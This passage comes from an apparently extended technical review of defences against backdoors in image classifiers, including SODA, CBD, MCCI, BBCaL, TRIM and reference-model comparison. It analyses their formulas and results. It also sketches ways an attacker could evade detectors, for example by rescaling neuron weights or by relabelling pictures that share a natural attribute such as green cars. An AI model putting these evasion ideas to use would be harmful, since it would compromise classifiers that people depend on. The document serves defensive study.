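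Another problem is that the index for 8 depends on how the deviation is calculated. The median score is −1.11 and the median distance is 1.16. With the factor of 1.4826, the index is 1.6, which is below the threshold. Without the factor, it is 2.4. The paper, however, defines the deviation as the mean of the distances, not their median. The table gives the indices under each reading, with the runner-up in brackets.

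| Deviation | Target class: 3 (runner-up 8) | Victim class: 8 (runner-up 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Median, with the factor | 4.4 (1.5) | 1.6 (1.3) |
| Median, without it | 6.6 (2.3) | 2.4 (1.9) |
| Mean, with the factor | 2.9 (1.0) | 1.5 (1.2) |
| Mean, without it | 4.3 (1.5) | 2.3 (1.8) |

Only the last reading flags exactly one class in each step, although the paper describes using the factor. The choice of reading does not affect the ranking, because class 3 has the lowest correlation and class 8 the highest score under any measure of spread. It could matter for a clean network, because some class always has the lowest correlation and only the threshold prevents SODA from reporting it as the target of a backdoor.

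### Constructing pictures and repairing weights

Knowing the pair of classes, SODA constructs its own examples of the backdoor. It starts from a clean picture i of the victim class and adjusts the pixels to increase

f_t(i) − λ‖i‖²

where f_t(i) is the score for the target class, ‖i‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ = 0.9 sets how strongly the second term keeps those values small. The adjustment stops once the network assigns the picture to the target class with enough confidence, or after 2,000 steps. Sun and colleagues made 100 such pictures for most networks.

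They expect the result to combine features of the victim class with the trigger, such as an 8 that gradually turns blue, but the formula doesn't require this. The optimiser could instead erase the left side of the 8 and produce a real 3, or find a faint pattern that means nothing to a person. Such a pattern would still give the repair something to correct, but a real 3 would do harm because the next step trains the network to call the picture an 8.

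That step minimises

L = L₁ − αL₂

over the clean pictures and the constructed ones. Both terms are cross-entropies, which for a single picture means −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to a certain label. In L₁ the label is the correct one, and for a constructed picture this is the class it started from. L₂ covers only the constructed pictures and uses the target class as the label. Subtracting it rewards the network for giving the target class a low probability, and α sets the size of the reward.

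Suppose the network gives a constructed picture a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 5% chance of being an 8. Then L₁ is 3.0 and L₂ is 0.1. If training changes these chances to 1% and 90%, L₁ falls to 0.1 and L₂ rises to 4.6, and both changes reduce the loss. Raising L₂ can reduce the loss without limit, because −log p keeps growing as p approaches 0. This may be one reason to keep the repair short. Sun and colleagues train for at most five passes through the data.

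The repair changes only weights on paths through the neurons whose attributions to the target class stand out. The other weights, which mostly support correct behaviour, are unchanged. For the digit network, this reduced the attack success rate from 98.3% to 0%, while accuracy fell from 98.2% to 97.5%. The small drop in accuracy suggests that the optimiser rarely, if ever, produced real 3s.

### Results on 21 networks

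The full test covered six datasets: CIFAR-10, MNIST-M, German traffic signs (43 classes), greyscale pictures of clothes (10 classes), hand signs of the American Sign Language alphabet (29 classes) and Caltech101, which has photographs of objects (101 classes). For each dataset, Sun and colleagues trained two backdoored networks and a clean one. For CIFAR-10, they also trained a second set of three using the larger ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18. They chose the triggers by hand and the target classes at random.

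SODA classified all 14 backdoored and seven clean networks correctly, and no detection took longer than three minutes. It also identified the right victim and target class for every backdoored network. This is much harder than detecting whether a backdoor exists, and luck can't explain it, because even ten classes form 90 ordered pairs and Caltech101's 101 classes form 10,100. After the repair, the attack success rate was 0% for every network.

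| Trigger and target class | Attack success before repair | Accuracy before repair | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green car → frog | 100% | 84.7% | −1.9 |
| Car by a striped wall → truck | 100% | 86.2% | −4.1 |
| Green car → frog (larger network) | 100% | 87.2% | −4.9 |
| Car by a striped wall → truck (larger network) | 83.3% | 87.8% | −3.6 |
| "Turn left" sign, dark background → 20 km/h limit | 96.7% | 97.7% | −0.3 |
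| "Keep left" sign, dark background → end of speed limit | 90.1% | 97.3% | −0.2 |
| T-shirt with horizontal stripes → pullover | 94.4% | 91.2% | −1.2 |
| Plaid shirt → coat | 97.6% | 91.2% | −2.8 |
| 8 on blue → 3 | 98.3% | 98.2% | −0.7 |
| 2 on black → 3 | 100% | 95.2% | +2.2 |
| Hand sign A in good light → E | 100% | 99.9% | −4.1 |
| Hand sign Z in poor light → L | 100% | 99.9% | −2.4 |
| Brain in black and white → Garfield | 100% | 83.3% | −2.4 |
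| Kangaroo on grass → "face easy" | 100% | 82.2% | −1.8 |

Before the repair, the average attack success rate was 97.2%. The repair lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on average, but by 3.6 points for the four CIFAR-10 networks. The sign-language network for the letter A went from almost no errors to misclassifying about one sign in 24, which might be too many errors for someone who depended on it.

The perfect scores are uncertain because the samples are small. If SODA raised false alarms on 35% of clean networks, it would still have about a 5% chance of raising none on seven. The repair results for CIFAR-10 also seem to rest on very few pictures. For other repair methods, the changes in attack success that Sun and colleagues report are all multiples of one seventh on the green-car networks and one sixth on the striped-wall networks. This suggests that the test set had seven green-car pictures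 and six striped-wall pictures. A repaired network that still misclassified a third of all green cars would have about a 6% chance of getting all seven right. The evidence from the blue 8s is better, because their success rates fit a test set of 59 pictures.

### Other detectors on the same networks

Sun and colleagues ran five other detectors on the 21 networks. Two of them, leave-one-out and SubSample, use influence estimation in place of causal attribution. Leave-one-out deletes a neuron and measures the change, and SubSample averages this over smaller groups of neurons of a fixed size. EX-RAY outputs a probability that the network has a backdoor, and anything above 0.5 counts as a detection in the table.

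| Detector | Backdoored networks flagged (of 14) | Right victim and target named | Clean networks flagged (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| EX-RAY | 9 | Not reported | 0 |
| K-Arm | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Leave-one-out | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| SubSample | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Neural Cleanse and K-Arm did no better than chance, as expected of methods that look for small triggers. K-Arm reported the same pair of classes in all three Caltech101 networks, including the clean one. One was "face easy", which closely resembles another face class in the dataset, so K-Arm had probably found a natural similarity.

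EX-RAY did better than the paper's general verdict on existing methods implies. It gave the two green-car networks probabilities of 0.98 and 0.94 of being backdoored, and the two clean CIFAR-10 networks 0.23 and 0.22. The colour of frogs therefore didn't lead it to clear the green-car networks, though in principle it could have. It also detected both striped-wall backdoors and both traffic-sign ones. It missed backdoors only on digits, hand signs and Caltech101, where its probabilities for clean and backdoored networks overlapped.

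### Repairing planted links as spurious ones

Sun and colleagues tried five repair methods, including DFR, which is meant for ordinary spurious correlations. DFR keeps the network's hidden layers and retrains only the last layer, which turns the final representation into class scores. The idea is that a network that relies on backgrounds has usually learned shapes too, so the last layer only has to weight the two differently. If planted and accidental correlations are the same kind of thing, DFR should work on both.

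It reduced the attack success rate below 15% in four of the 14 networks: one of the traffic-sign networks, the one for striped T-shirts and the two for digits. In most of the others, the backdoor stayed nearly intact. For the green cars, attack success fell from 100% to 71% in the smaller network and to 86% in the larger one. The table uses the same 15% limit for all the methods and averages the change in accuracy over the 14 networks.

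| Method | How it repairs the network | Attack success below 15% | Average accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Retrains weights around responsible neurons | 14 | 2.0 |
| ANP | Prunes sensitive neurons | 5 | 1.9 |
| NAD | Trains the network to imitate a cleaner copy | 5 | 2.6 |
| DFR | Retrains the last layer | 4 | 2.3 |
| MOTH | Pushes classes further apart | 1 | 11.1 |
| Randomized smoothing | Averages answers over noisy copies of the input | 0 | 1.7 |

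DFR probably fails because of its clean set. Retraining the last layer can weaken a link only if some of the training pictures contradict it. A defender who knows she wants to break the correlation between waterbirds and water can look for pictures of waterbirds on land. With a hidden trigger, she doesn't know what to look for, and her clean set contains hardly any green cars. SODA has no more green cars than DFR, but it makes its own counterexamples by altering pictures of clean cars until the network classifies them as frogs, then labelling them "car". DFR can't do this because it doesn't identify the two classes.

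The comparison doesn't show how much each part of SODA contributes. Adding SODA's constructed pictures to DFR's clean set would have helped test whether choosing the weights by causal attribution helps. If DFR then did as well as SODA, the gain would come from naming the right pair of classes.

### How causal the method is

SODA's intervention is a real one, in that the program changes a variable and observes what follows. But in the last hidden layer the result is probably something one could read directly from the network's weights. If the class scores are a weighted sum of that layer's activations,

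y_c = Σ_k w_ck x_k + d_c

where w_ck is the weight from neuron k to class c and d_c is a constant, then replacing x_k by ax_k + b changes the average score by

w_ck × ((a − 1)E[x_k] + b)

With a = b = 1, the first term in the brackets disappears and the change is the weight w_ck. The causal attribution is then |w_ck| for any picture.

This is an inference from the formulas, and it depends on two details. The scores must be the raw ones, before the network converts them into probabilities. They seem to be, because several of the scores for "3" in the digit example are negative. There must also be no non-linear function between the neuron and the scores. Sun and colleagues have released their program, so anyone can test the inference by running the program on random noise instead of clean pictures. If the inference is right, the correlations will not change.

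The search for the target class would then need no clean data. Repeating it for each source class would give the same profile every time, and the size of b would not matter, because multiplying every attribution by the same number leaves a correlation unchanged. SODA took 51 seconds to examine the green-car network, and perhaps spent most of that time measuring numbers already stored in the file. The clean pictures would still be needed to find the victim class and for the repair.

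The same formula explains why leave-one-out does worse. Deleting a neuron sets its activation to 0, which changes the average score by |w_ck| × E[x_k]. For a neuron that clean pictures don't activate, this change is 0 however large the weight. So the offset matters here because it removes the activation from the measurement.

Taking the absolute value also discards the sign. A neuron that adds 2 to the "frog" score and one that subtracts 2 get the same attribution, though only the first could make the network call a car a frog. The paper does not test whether signed profiles would separate the target class more clearly.

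In earlier layers, a neuron's effect passes through non-linear functions, so the attribution depends on the picture and the program has to measure it. Sun and colleagues tried this on three of the CIFAR-10 networks. Using a layer slightly further from the output, the method gave the right answer for all three in about twice the time. With a middle layer, it detected the green cars but missed the striped wall, and took over two hours per network. With a layer near the input, it missed both backdoors after nearly ten hours each. They suggest that early layers capture simple features with less influence on the output. The method can therefore work without the linear shortcut, but it worked best close to the layer where the shortcut applies.

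Sun and colleagues cite Judea Pearl, who divides causal questions into three levels: what one can learn by seeing, by doing and by imagining how things might have gone otherwise. Changing neurons belongs to the second level. The search for the victim class belongs to the first because it only observes scores on ordinary pictures. Neither step changes the colour of a car. The attributions show which neurons affect the "frog" score, but not which attributes those neurons respond to or whether those attributes are a valid reason for the label.

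A neuron that responds to frogs' legs also has a large causal effect on the prediction "frog", as it should. SODA distinguishes the planted link from the genuine one only in the next step, a purely statistical search for an outlier among the correlations. This search assumes that a backdoor makes the profile of its target class differ from the others by more than classes naturally differ from each other.

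### An attacker who knows the method

To see whether an attacker could avoid detection, Sun and colleagues trained nine more digit networks with the loss

(1 − ρ) L_cce + ρ S

L_cce is the ordinary classification loss. S is the standard deviation, across a batch, of the correlation between each picture's last-hidden-layer activations and the batch's average activations. A small S means all pictures produce similarly typical activations, and ρ sets the weight given to S.

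With ρ between 0.1 and 0.6, SODA detected the backdoor in every network, and the networks' accuracy stayed above 98%. At 0.7, SODA still detected the backdoor, although accuracy had dropped to 77%. It missed the backdoor at 0.8 and 0.9, but those networks classified only 21% and 11% of the digits correctly, so nobody would use them. Sun and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't evade SODA without ruining the network's accuracy.

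The test may have targeted the wrong quantity. If the attributions equal the weights, SODA's search for the target class doesn't depend on the activations, so making them more uniform would affect the search only indirectly. An attacker could instead penalise differences between the classes' weight profiles, or scale the weights and activations of selected neurons in opposite directions. Doubling a neuron's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves every score unchanged but alters the profiles that SODA compares. An attacker might therefore disguise the target class with no loss of accuracy, though this too is an inference that needs testing.

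Such an attacker would have to control training or edit the finished network. SODA's threat model rules this out, but Berta and colleagues allow it. They point out that the attacker could also train a backdoor into every class, which might leave the outlier test without a normal class for comparison.

### Planted links and unusual classes

A class can also be an outlier because it has a distinctive genuine feature. Suppose that the class in the invented four-neuron example is "deer" and that the first neuron responds to antlers. No other class in CIFAR-10 has antlers, so a clean network might give that neuron an attribution of 0.9 for "deer" and little for the other classes. "Deer" would then have the same profile as the poisoned "frog", with a correlation of 0.

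Sun and colleagues have some evidence that this rarely causes trouble. For each backdoored network, they tested a clean one with the same architecture and dataset, and SODA found no backdoor in any of the clean ones. The class "frog" was an outlier in the poisoned CIFAR-10 networks but not in the clean ones, so the poisoning must have made it one. They also trained four clean digit networks, each with 5,000 pictures of every other digit but with 5,000, 1,500, 500 or 50 pictures of 5s. SODA found no backdoor in any of the four, even the one with only 50 pictures of 5s. The traffic-sign and Caltech101 datasets are also naturally unbalanced.

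The absence of false alarms is surprising if SODA uses a threshold of 2 throughout. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of ordinary values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre. The seven clean networks have a total of 213 classes, so about five should have been flagged by chance, and the probability of none is below 1%. The paper says that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier, but the 5% is how often ordinary values lie that far from the centre on either side. Perhaps the correlations in clean networks have fewer low values than a normal distribution, or perhaps the experiments used stricter thresholds for some datasets. SODA's code repository recommends several settings for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 alone, and Berta and colleagues chose the best of them, which suggests that the procedure involves more tuning than the paper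 describes.

Berta and colleagues also found that clean networks assign far more unfamiliar pictures to some classes than to others. They describe some classes as specific and others as generic. This is a different measure from SODA's correlations. When they retested SODA on backdoors made by adding outside images to a class, it performed much worse than in the original experiments.

The clean networks in Sun and colleagues' tests came from standard datasets with mostly correct labels. None had a known accidental link as strong as the planted ones, so the tests don't show whether SODA would flag such a link. It would have to flag the tired labeller's green cars, because the same pictures and labels produce the same network whether the mislabelling was deliberate or not. Sun and colleagues planted the kangaroos-on-grass link by changing labels, but a careless collector could accidentally produce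 a similar background link.

SODA can't examine a network with only two classes. This rules out networks trained on the Waterbirds data, which otherwise seems a natural test of this, and detectors that sort faces into real and fake. SODA compares each class's profile with those of the other classes. With only two classes, both get the same correlation, so neither can be an outlier.

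## Treating the trigger as a confounder

SODA intervenes on neurons, so its causal claims concern the network. Other defences draw the causal graph over the training data, with the attacker as one of its variables. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, use three variables: the image X, its recorded label Y, and B, which is 1 if the attacker poisoned the example and 0 if not. The attacker adds a trigger to the image and changes the label, and the content of the image also affects the label:

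X ← B → Y, and X → Y

B is therefore a confounder, and X ← B → Y is a back-door path in the statistical sense. If the defender knew B for every example, they could remove its influence through back-door adjustment, which averages the predictions for B = 1 and B = 0, weighted by how common each value is.

Suppose 10% of the training examples are poisoned, including an image of a turtle with a sticker, labeled "dog". Let B be 1 if an example is poisoned and 0 otherwise. The turtle's label is "dog" when B = 1 and would be "turtle" when B = 0. Averaging over B, weighted by how often each value occurs, gives "dog" a probability of 0.1 and "turtle" 0.9, so the adjusted prediction is "turtle". But the defender doesn't know B, so Zhang and colleagues try to separate the trigger's influence from that of the genuine features using a pair of networks.

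### Two networks, one of them meant to be bad

Their method, Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD), trains directly on the poisoned data and needs no clean set. It has three steps:

1. Train a network f_B on all the data for only a few passes, for example five, and then freeze it. It should have learned the backdoor and not much else.
2. Train a second network f_C for 100 passes, so that it predicts the labels from a representation that is independent of f_B's.
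3. Discard f_B and use f_C.

Let R and Z be the representations in the last hidden layers of f_B and f_C. Ideally, f_C would minimise

β I(Z; X) − I(Z; Y) + I(Z; R)

where I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is 0 if they are independent. Z should keep little about the image beyond what it needs, reveal as much as possible about the label, and reveal nothing about R. These quantities are hard to compute, so CBD replaces each with something a program can optimise:

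- For the first term, it uses β‖z‖², a penalty on large activations.
- For the second, it uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss, with a weight w(x) for each example.
- For the third, it trains another small network, the discriminator, to tell whether a pair (z, r) comes from one image or from two different ones. f_C learns to make the pairs indistinguishable. If the discriminator can't tell them apart, Z probably reveals little about R.

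The weight compares the two networks' losses on the example:

w(x) = CE(f_B(x), y) / (CE(f_B(x), y) + CE(f_C(x), y))

If f_B has already learned the sticker, its loss on the turtle labelled "dog" might be 0.01, while f_C's is 2. The weight is then about 0.005, so f_C learns almost nothing from that example. An ordinary picture on which both losses are 1 gets a weight of 0.5.

All of this depends on f_B learning the backdoor first. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found backdoors are easier to learn than genuine features. In their experiments, the loss on poisoned examples was almost 0 after five passes, when f_B had not converged on the clean ones. This makes sense for a sticker, which looks much the same in every picture and always comes with the same label, whereas turtles look different from one picture to the next.

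Many other defences rely on the same head start. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes it as a key insight behind defences that act during training. *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense* (2025), however, argues that using heuristics to pick out poisoned data makes a defence more vulnerable. Its method tries to infer the clean labels instead.

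### Six artificial attacks

The main experiments used six attacks, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The table gives the attack success rate after training with CBD. Without a defence, the rate was above 98% for all six attacks.

| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Checkerboard patch | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Trojan | Patch | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
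| Blend | Second image, faintly mixed in | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| SIG | Wave pattern, labels left correct | 0.3% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Dynamic | Pattern that varies with the image | 0.9% | 1.0% | Not tested |
| WaNet | Slight warping of the image | 4.2% | 3.1% | Not tested |
| Average | | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.9% |

Models trained with CBD averaged 87.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.1% for undefended training on the same poisoned data and 89.1% for training on clean data. When there was no attack, CBD lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Training took 10–20% longer than usual. On average, CBD left weaker backdoors than any of the five other defences in the comparison.

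A low attack success rate does not mean that the model classifies triggered images correctly. If it labels a turtle as a cat when the attacker's target was some other class, the attack has failed but the label is still wrong.

None of the six triggers is a natural attribute. Zhang and colleagues suspect that CBD did worst on WaNet, and on SIG with traffic signs, because f_B, the first network, has more trouble capturing subtle triggers. They say that CBD becomes ineffective if f_B misses the backdoor.

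### Where the attacker's arrow points

The graph doesn't fit the green cars. In the attack of Sun and colleagues, nobody changes the image, so there is no arrow from B to X. The attacker looks at the picture and decides whether to relabel it:

X → B → Y

B is now on the causal path from the image to the label, rather than a common cause of both. Adjusting for confounders does not remove the effect of this path, because colour does affect the recorded label. To get the label "car", the defender would have to set B to 0 by intervention and ask what the label would have been without the attacker's interference.

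The graph does fit the other kind of semantic backdoor. When Berta and colleagues add pictures of fish to the class "truck", the attacker supplies both the picture and the label, so B causes both.

CBD could still work on green cars because the algorithm depends only on f_B learning the planted correlation early, not on the direction of the causal arrow.

### Is a rare attribute learned early?

With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, f_B trains on 5,000 triggered pictures in each pass, or 25,000 in five passes. With 30 green cars, it trains on only 150 in five passes. The lowest poisoning rate that Zhang and colleagues tested was 1%, or 500 pictures per pass.

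If f_B doesn't learn the rule in time, the weights could make things worse. Suppose f_B still classifies a green car as a car, so its loss on the label "frog" is 3, while f_C has begun to memorise the false label and has a loss of 0.5. The weight is then 3/3.5, or 0.86, compared with 0.5 for a typical example, so CBD would train f_C more heavily on the mislabelled green cars than on ordinary pictures.

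*Just Train Twice* uses a similar procedure against accidental shortcuts. It trains one network briefly, then gives extra weight to the examples that network got wrong. This helps with rare exceptions that are correctly labeled, such as a waterbird on land. However, a network's loss cannot distinguish these from rare exceptions with false labels, such as the green car.

There is some evidence that networks learn natural triggers late. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by relabelling unedited training pictures that shared a natural feature, such as a background colour. The network fit the relabelled pictures slowly enough for the attack to resist defences that look for fast learning. However, the backdoor worked on test pictures early in training. The test pictures came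 from an image generator, so only the training half of the attack meets both of Sun and colleagues' conditions.

Green cars might behave differently, because green is already evidence for "frog". A network that has learned colours but not yet wheels could classify them as frogs within a few passes over the data, and CBD would then give them little weight. A kangaroo on grass has no comparable feature that already suggests its false label, "face easy". Training f_B on Sun and colleagues' poisoned datasets and recording its loss on the relabelled pictures would test this and take little compute.

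Zhang and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to slow the learning of the backdoor by adding faint noise that makes the poisoned images harder to fit. CBD still reduced the attack success rate to 4.3%. They think this is because the noise was tuned to one network and lost its effect on a freshly initialised one. A natural attribute that is slow to learn doesn't depend on tuned noise, so this result gives little reassurance that CBD would work when such an attribute is the trigger.

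### Frequencies as a record of the attack

In *Mind Control through Causal Inference*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2025) start from the same graph but try to adjust for the attack directly. B is unrecorded, so they use the image's frequency spectrum as a stand-in. The spectrum describes the image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and artificial triggers often leave unusual frequencies in it.

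Their method, MCCI, trains two networks together. A large one receives the image, a much smaller one receives its spectrum, and a final layer combines their representations to predict the label. The small network is meant to take over recognising attacks. At test time, MCCI replaces the image's spectrum with that of a clean image, which gives a counterfactual prediction of the label the image would have if it were clean. Unlike CBD, MCCI doesn't need a first stage to isolate the backdoor. Hu and colleagues consider that stage a weakness of earlier methods because some backdoors are hard to isolate.

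An unedited photograph should have an ordinary spectrum. The spectrum may still contain the colour green, since the transform discards no information, but green also appears in harmless pictures, such as those of frogs. A small network that learned to treat green as a sign of an attack would misclassify thousands of pictures.

The adjustment also requires every kind of image to occur both with and without an attack. If the attacker has relabelled every green car, this requirement isn't met, because there are no green cars with B = 0. Strictly speaking, it isn't met for a sticker either, because clean images don't have one. In both cases the network has to generalise from images without the trigger, which is easier when the trigger is a small patch on an otherwise familiar image.

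### Adding noise to the input

A user who reaches a model only through an online service can't retrain it or inspect its neurons. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *BBCaL*, designed a test for this situation that needs only the input and the predicted label. They draw one graph for clean inputs, where the image determines the prediction, and another for triggered inputs, where the attack A affects both:

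image ← A → prediction

The second arrow here means that the trained network responds to the trigger, whereas in CBD's graph it meant that the attacker changed a label in the training data.

The intervention is to add random noise in increasing amounts. From an input x, the program makes seven versions x_j = x + α_j ε, where ε is Gaussian noise and α_j rises from 0 in steps of 0.2. It then records the first version whose label differs from the original one:

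FPS(x) = min{j : f(x_j) ≠ f(x_1)}

This is the flip position score. There are three typical reactions:

- The label of a clean image holds for a while, then changes as the noise hides the content.
- If the attacker uses the same trigger on every image, the label stays at the target class. With a trigger t, (x + t) + noise is the same as (x + noise) + t, which is simply another image with the trigger, and the trigger works on any image.
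- If the attacker tailors the trigger to each image, the label changes almost at once, because the trigger no longer matches the altered image.

BBCaL therefore flags inputs with a very low or very high score. Across nine attacks, its area under the ROC curve averaged 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on both traffic signs and a subset of ImageNet.

False alarms are a problem for BBCaL. With the checkerboard patch on CIFAR-10, it caught all the triggered images, but only 85% of the images it flagged had a trigger. If half the test set was clean, BBCaL rejected about 18% of the clean images. Abbasi and colleagues list false positives and delay as general drawbacks of testing inputs this way.

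Two of Hu and colleagues' nine attacks are ones they describe as semantic, a photo filter and an effect that gives pictures a sunset look. BBCaL's area under the curve was 0.77–0.80 for the filter and 0.82–0.90 for the sunset effect. In an additional test on CIFAR-10 with Lin and colleagues' composite attack, it was 0.76, and BBCaL caught 62% of the triggered images. Hu and colleagues explain that the label survives the first noise but changes sooner than with a patch, so the scores are closer to those of clean images. All three attacks edit the picture, so none tests an unmodified natural trigger.

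Their explanation suggests that a green car would be harder still. The equation above requires a trigger that works on any image, and green paint works only on cars. Noise gradually hides the wheels but leaves the average colour roughly unchanged. The network might keep predicting "frog", first because of the planted rule and later because the image is a green blur. A real green frog could keep its label for just as long, so BBCaL would flag both pictures or neither. Noise also can't remove "green" while keeping "car".

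### Attributions to a class the network didn't choose

In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) use "counterfactual" in another sense. They leave the picture unchanged and measure how much each neuron in the last hidden layer contributes to a class that the network did not predict. If the same few neurons contribute strongly to "frog" across many clean pictures of other things, they may belong to a backdoor. The method then activates these neurons a few at a time, at twice the layer's highest activation, and records how the network's accuracy falls. In a backdoored network, accuracy should fall sharply after a few neurons are activated. A second network, trained on hundreds of clean and backdoored models, classifies the resulting curves.

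The method needs the trigger to be concentrated in a few neurons that also respond to ordinary pictures. In tests on models from the TrojAI competition, the area under the curve was 0.83 for coloured polygons but 0.65 for photo filters, which affect the whole picture. The area was 0.95 when the backdoor worked on every class but 0.55, barely better than guessing, when it had only one victim class. The green-car backdoor has one victim class and a trigger that is no more localised than a filter. Sikka and colleagues did not test natural attributes.

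### Editing one thing in a picture

A more direct test is to change the suspected cause in the picture and leave everything else as it was. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, do this by region. Their method, TRIM, needs only the model's predictions and works as follows:

1. A segmentation program divides the picture into regions.
2. TRIM discards regions that cover more than 25% of the picture, since these are probably the main object or the background.
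3. For each remaining region, an inpainting program replaces the region with something that fits its surroundings.
4. If the model's label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious.
5. It fills in all the marked regions of the original picture together, and the model classifies the result.

Each altered picture is a counterfactual that shows the same scene without one of its parts. On CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 97.9% to 3.8%, while accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.8%. The trigger closest to a natural one was an object that the attacker edits into the picture. On ten ImageNet classes, TRIM reduced that attack's success rate from 91.6% to 5.1%, while accuracy fell by more than five points. TRIM did worst on triggers tailored to each input, where 16.3% of attacks still succeeded.

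The method would probably also work on some unedited triggers. Sunglasses are a small region, and a face without them is still the same person's face. Jeans beside a guitar might work too, if they don't fill too much of the picture. But a car's colour isn't a separate region. If the car covers more than a quarter of the picture, TRIM never examines it. If the car is smaller, TRIM removes the whole car, which leaves no car for the model to recognise, and the label changes.

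A region also isn't necessarily a trigger just because removing it changes the label. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge that removing the content a model needs for its task also changes the label, so they exclude large regions. But this rule only filters by size, and genuine features can be small. In a photo of a small bird in a wide sky, the bird is a genuine reason to answer "bird", but TRIM could mark it as suspicious and paint it over.

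To separate "green" from "car", the defender has to edit the attribute itself. An image editor could repaint ordinary cars in several colours, which is the intervention do(colour = green) applied to the model's input. The defender wouldn't need photographs of green cars, so the test would avoid the main weakness of a small clean set. If a network calls 1% of the cars "frog" when they are red, blue or white, but 95% when they are green, then colour affects the answer when it shouldn't.

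None of the defences above runs this test, and it has several difficulties. The defender must think of colour, or try a long list of attributes on every class. The editor might also change the shading or leave artificial edges, and the network could react to those. The result will rarely be as clear as 95%. A clean network might misclassify some repainted cars too, perhaps 5% or 20%, so to know whether 30% is suspicious, the defender has to measure how often clean networks misclassify the same pictures.

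## Comparing a suspect model with trusted reference models

To find out how often clean networks misclassify repainted cars, a defender needs clean networks trained on the same data in the same way. Berta and colleagues consider a defender who can train such networks, and base a detector on comparing the suspect model with them.

### Ordering a model as a test

In one scenario, a consumer protection authority wants to check a company that trains models for clients. The authority poses as an ordinary client and gives the company a dataset that the authority knows is clean. It also specifies the network's architecture and the training recipe, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. When the company delivers the model, the authority has to decide whether the company secretly added other training images.

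Two honest training runs of the same model produce different networks because of small numerical differences, partly due to parallel computing. The authority therefore can't check a provider's model just by training the same model itself and looking for identical weights. A dishonest provider can pass off the changes caused by a backdoor as normal variation, so the authority has to measure how much honest runs differ.

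To do this, it trains a small pool of reference models, usually 14 clean and 14 poisoned. The clean ones differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. Each poisoned one has a backdoor of the authority's own choosing. The score of a suspect model θ is its median distance from the clean reference models θ_i:

s(θ) = median of d(θ, θ_i)

The authority flags the model if this score exceeds a threshold ν. It uses the poisoned reference models only to help set ν, so they don't need to contain the provider's backdoor, which the authority can't know. They only need to be about as far from the clean models as a model with that backdoor would be.

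The authority picks the threshold that gives the highest value of Youden's J on its own pool:

J = TPR + TNR − 1

TPR is the true positive rate, and TNR is the true negative rate, the share of clean models that the detector clears. J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that guesses or flags everything. Suppose clean models score between 0.08 and 0.12 and poisoned ones between 0.20 and 0.40. Any threshold from 0.12 up to 0.20 then gives J = 1, and the authority takes the midpoint, 0.16.

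With 14 poisoned and 14 clean models, 14 × J is the number of poisoned models flagged minus the number of clean models flagged. A J of 0.07, for example, means the detector flagged only one more poisoned model than clean models.

### Measuring the distance between two models

The distance d compares the class scores that two models give to the same pictures. If z₁ and z₂ are their vectors of class scores for one picture, the cosine distance is

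1 − (z₁ · z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

The cosine distance between two models' scores is 0 if the scores are in the same proportions, even if one model's scores are all twice as large. Suppose a clean model scores a photograph of a horse (9, 1, 0) for "horse", "truck" and "frog", and a poisoned model scores it (8, 1, 1). The distance is 0.01. If the clean model scores a picture of an apple (1, 3, 2) and the poisoned model scores it (9, 1, 0), the distance is 0.65.

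Berta and colleagues summarize the difference between the two models as the standard deviation of these distances over a set of pictures. This probably works well because a backdoor in one class causes large differences on a few pictures and small ones on the rest. If 90 pictures have a distance of 0.05 and ten have 0.65, the average is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.18. Two clean models that differ by 0.11 on every picture have the same average but a standard deviation of 0.

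They chose the cosine distance and the standard deviation after trying 100 combinations of picture set, distance and aggregation on four pools of models. The results on those pools are therefore slightly optimistic, although the same choices also worked well on some other architectures and datasets.

The choice of images also matters. The authority can use training images, test images, random noise, or test images altered to mislead the suspect model, but none of these is likely to resemble the provider's secret images. It can also generate images from the suspect model itself.

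### Fruit that a network calls horses

Model inversion uses a trained model to construct inputs that produce a chosen response. Berta and colleagues use it in two steps to look for pictures that the suspect model confidently assigns to a class but represents differently from that class's real examples.

The program starts from a training picture of class y, whose representation in the last hidden layer is h. It looks for another representation h* that minimises

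γ cos(h, h*) − p_y(h*)

where cos is the cosine similarity, p_y is the probability that the last layer gives to class y, and γ = 0.1. The small γ makes a confident prediction matter more than being different. For example, a representation with a similarity of 0.9 to h and a probability of 0.99 gets −0.90. One with a similarity of 0.1 and a probability of 0.97 gets −0.96, so the program prefers it. One with a similarity of −0.2 but a probability of only 0.5 gets −0.52 and loses to both.

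The second step constructs a picture whose representation is close to h* and which the model still assigns to y. The program trains a small network to draw the picture rather than adjusting the pixels directly. This favours realistic images over meaningless patterns. The program repeats the process until it has ten pictures per class, each of which the model assigns to the intended class with a probability of at least 0.5.

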